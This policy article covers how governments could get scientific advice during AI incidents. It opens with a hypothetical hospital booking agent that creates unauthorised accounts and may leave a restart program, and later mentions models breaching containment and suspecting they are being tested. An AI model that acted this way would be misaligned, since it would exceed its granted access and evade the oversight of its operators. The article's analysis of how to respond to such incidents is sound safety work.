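Suppose that at 9am on a Monday, a hospital engineer finds that an AI agent has created an account for itself in the appointment-booking software. A clinic in another city had been using the agent to reduce missed appointments. By noon, a second hospital finds the same thing. That meets one of the triggers, so the lead convenes eight experts at 1pm. Another 38 hospitals use the same software. The agent's developer, Company B, says it has shut the agent down.

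By 1pm on Tuesday the minister must decide what to do about the 38 hospitals. The advisers warn that nobody outside Company B has confirmed the shutdown, and that the agent may have left behind a program that restarts it. Switching off the booking software would be safest, but would disrupt thousands of appointments. Doing nothing would cause no disruption that day. Blocking the software's internet connections would keep out an agent running elsewhere, and staff could still make bookings by phone. The advisers cannot yet say how likely it is that the agent has reached more hospitals. The minister doesn't need to know this before blocking the connections, because doing so would cause little disruption, and orders the block that afternoon.

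By Thursday Company B has handed over its records of 40,000 other jobs. The agent created an unauthorised account in four of them, or one in 10,000. Testers have also run the agent 50 times on a copy of the booking software, and it behaved perfectly. This offers almost no reassurance, because at a rate of one in 10,000 there would be a 99.5% chance of 50 clean runs even if the agent did not detect that it was in a test.

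Engineers have checked 12 of the 38 hospitals, chosen at random, and found no sign of the agent. But if the agent had reached three of the 38, a check of 12 would have a 31% chance of missing all three, so the advisers cannot say that the other 26 are safe. The minister has to decide which hospitals to reconnect, and whether to ask Company B to withdraw the agent from all its customers. Seven advisers think the company only needs to stop the agent from creating accounts. The eighth suspects that the company's records are incomplete and favours full withdrawal. The minister reconnects the 12 hospitals and asks for full withdrawal, because clinics can manage without a booking agent for a while. A minister can reasonably side with one adviser against seven when the cautious option causes little disruption.

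After two weeks, engineers have checked every hospital and found one more unauthorised account, which the agent never used. An outside tester has confirmed the cause: the software company had used the same administrator password at every hospital. The minister has to decide whether to let the agent return and whether to require separate passwords. The advisers publish their conclusions and promise to look again if another of Company B's agents creates an account without permission.

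### What the EU has

The EU has the most complete arrangement on paper. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel's fields include testing what models can do, cyberattacks and developers' security, according to its page on the Commission's website. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Qualified applicants who were not selected go on a reserve list.

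The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), but it doesn't have to.

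The procedure looks slow for an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members, or 31 votes, to approve an alert. To request a company's records, a member needs the support of 20 members, and the AI Office can still refuse. If the company hands over its records, only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally three people in all, may see them. As many as 28 members might therefore have to rely on three colleagues' account of the records when voting for an alert. The rules pay members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

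Some of this is easy to fix. The panel writes its own rules of procedure and can include a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. The panel can also correct or withdraw an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rules. Having that option should make members less afraid to issue an alert on incomplete evidence.

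The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained full investigative powers. The panel had no members for ten of those 12 months. It held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October 2026, 15 days after Australia's prime minister made the Medicare breach public. It then contributed questions to the requests for information in which the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case of a model breaching containment and whether the EU was affected. But the panel was still settling the scope of its first work when it met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

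For now, the panel seems better suited to writing the two-week paper than to advising on the first day of an emergency. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired outside specialists, including the testing organisation METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models are escaping human oversight. These specialists might be able to respond faster than the panel if their contracts allow it.

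### What the United States and the UK are planning

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has the opposite strengths. It has a clear leader in Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who reports to the president and his chief of staff. The other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures. Its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October 2026.

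After the force's first meeting, Clayton said it had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the companies' voluntary accord with the White House and staying in dialogue with them, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He also wants a process for companies to report incidents promptly, and the force is considering making reports mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. On 12 November the force was still working on national reporting standards, according to CNA, and it discussed how to let banks, energy companies and other essential services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Such protection would be useful because the 2015 law protecting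 companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

The government would learn about an incident through a reporting process, but somebody would still have to explain what it meant. The force has asked PCAST for a report on AI risks, but has not announced a roster of scientists to call in an emergency. It could ask the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to keep one.

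The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in a speech on 12 October to develop ways to respond to incidents involving AI agents, particularly to contain them and support the people affected (Professional Security, *Minister on AI, comment*, 2026). Tech.eu reports that the government is doing this work with the NCSC and AISI. The government will also examine how to identify and report near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

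Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the plans in ITPro's article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She said they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers, and she feared that any duty to report might fall only on the victims. Her criticism is fair, although the UK already has more of what it needs than most countries. The GCSA can call SAGE together early, and AISI's scientists know the models. The UK mainly lacks fixed deadlines for the advice and a right to see company records during an incident.

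### The International AI Safety Report

Advisers who meet on the first day also need a recent account of what AI models can do. The best-known one is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK commissioned in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says the experts could cite work without peer review if they judged it original, influential and open about its methods. They needed that freedom because researchers often publish important AI results without waiting for peer review. But they had no way to use companies' confidential data, as *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out.

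Bengio, as chair, had full editorial control. The report describes the main scientific disputes, and members of the advisory panel can record dissent. Ireland's representative did so for the May 2024 interim edition, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative". This is a quick way to handle disagreement, but readers can't tell from a lone dissent how many other members partly agreed with it.

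The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, works much more slowly. Its authors discuss the evidence until they reach agreement, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the competing interpretations and use standard terms for uncertainty. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues also mention accusations that the IPCC has made its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. They recommend two AI reports, a slow one that governments help to write and an annual one led by independent scientists.

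In October 2025, Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between the annual reports because important changes in AI were happening within months.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reports and about 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones. Over a five-year IPCC cycle it would grow more than 32,000-fold, but nobody should extrapolate the trend that far.

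Time spent writing makes the problem worse. If the newest evidence in an annual report is three months old at publication, it will be 15 months old just before the next report, and task length will have grown about 13-fold. If updates came every six months and their newest evidence was one month old at publication, the growth would be about 3.4-fold. The lead of an emergency roster could keep a two-page summary of the main test results and revise it every two months, in which time task length would grow by about 40%.

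However, task length does not measure risk. A model that can handle accounting jobs eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and an agent with the right password can do great harm in a minute. Existing tests are also close to their limit. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours to 128 in a year, and a person would need more than three working weeks to complete one such task for comparison. Advisers may therefore lose their clearest measure of progress.

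### Where the pandemic is a poor guide

SAGE could start from plans for influenza because doctors had seen several influenza pandemics. AI advisers have few base rates, meaning records of how often a kind of event has happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that the usual methods for estimating the risk of a nuclear or aerospace accident start with a list of the ways a system can fail. General-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for such a list, and researchers have not agreed on a replacement. AISI's 10 bad runs in 122 give a rate of 8%, but 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in a single hacking test, so the figure is not a sound estimate for an agent that books hotel rooms. The UK has good reason to collect reports of near misses, which would gradually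 provide better rates.

Commercial secrecy also limits who can check the advice. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and laboratories around the world could start work on it within days. But an AI agent's records usually stay with one company.

Test results also need more caution than laboratory results on a virus, because an AI model may suspect that it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did when AISI tested it. Advisers should therefore give more weight to records of what an agent did in real use, even though these usually come from the developer.

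An AI emergency may be easier to contain than a pandemic, at least at first, because a developer can often shut down an agent within minutes. That advantage disappears if someone has stolen a copy of the model, so advisers should find out on the first day whether that has happened.

Governments have no common scale for how bad an AI incident is, so one could easily call an incident minor while another calls it grave. SAGE could count deaths, hospital admissions and intensive care beds. For AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish degrees of loss of control, but governments have not adopted these categories. Until they agree on a scale, advisers can report for every incident how many organisations the AI agent reached, whether it is still running, whether anyone can stop it, and how long essential services will take to recover.
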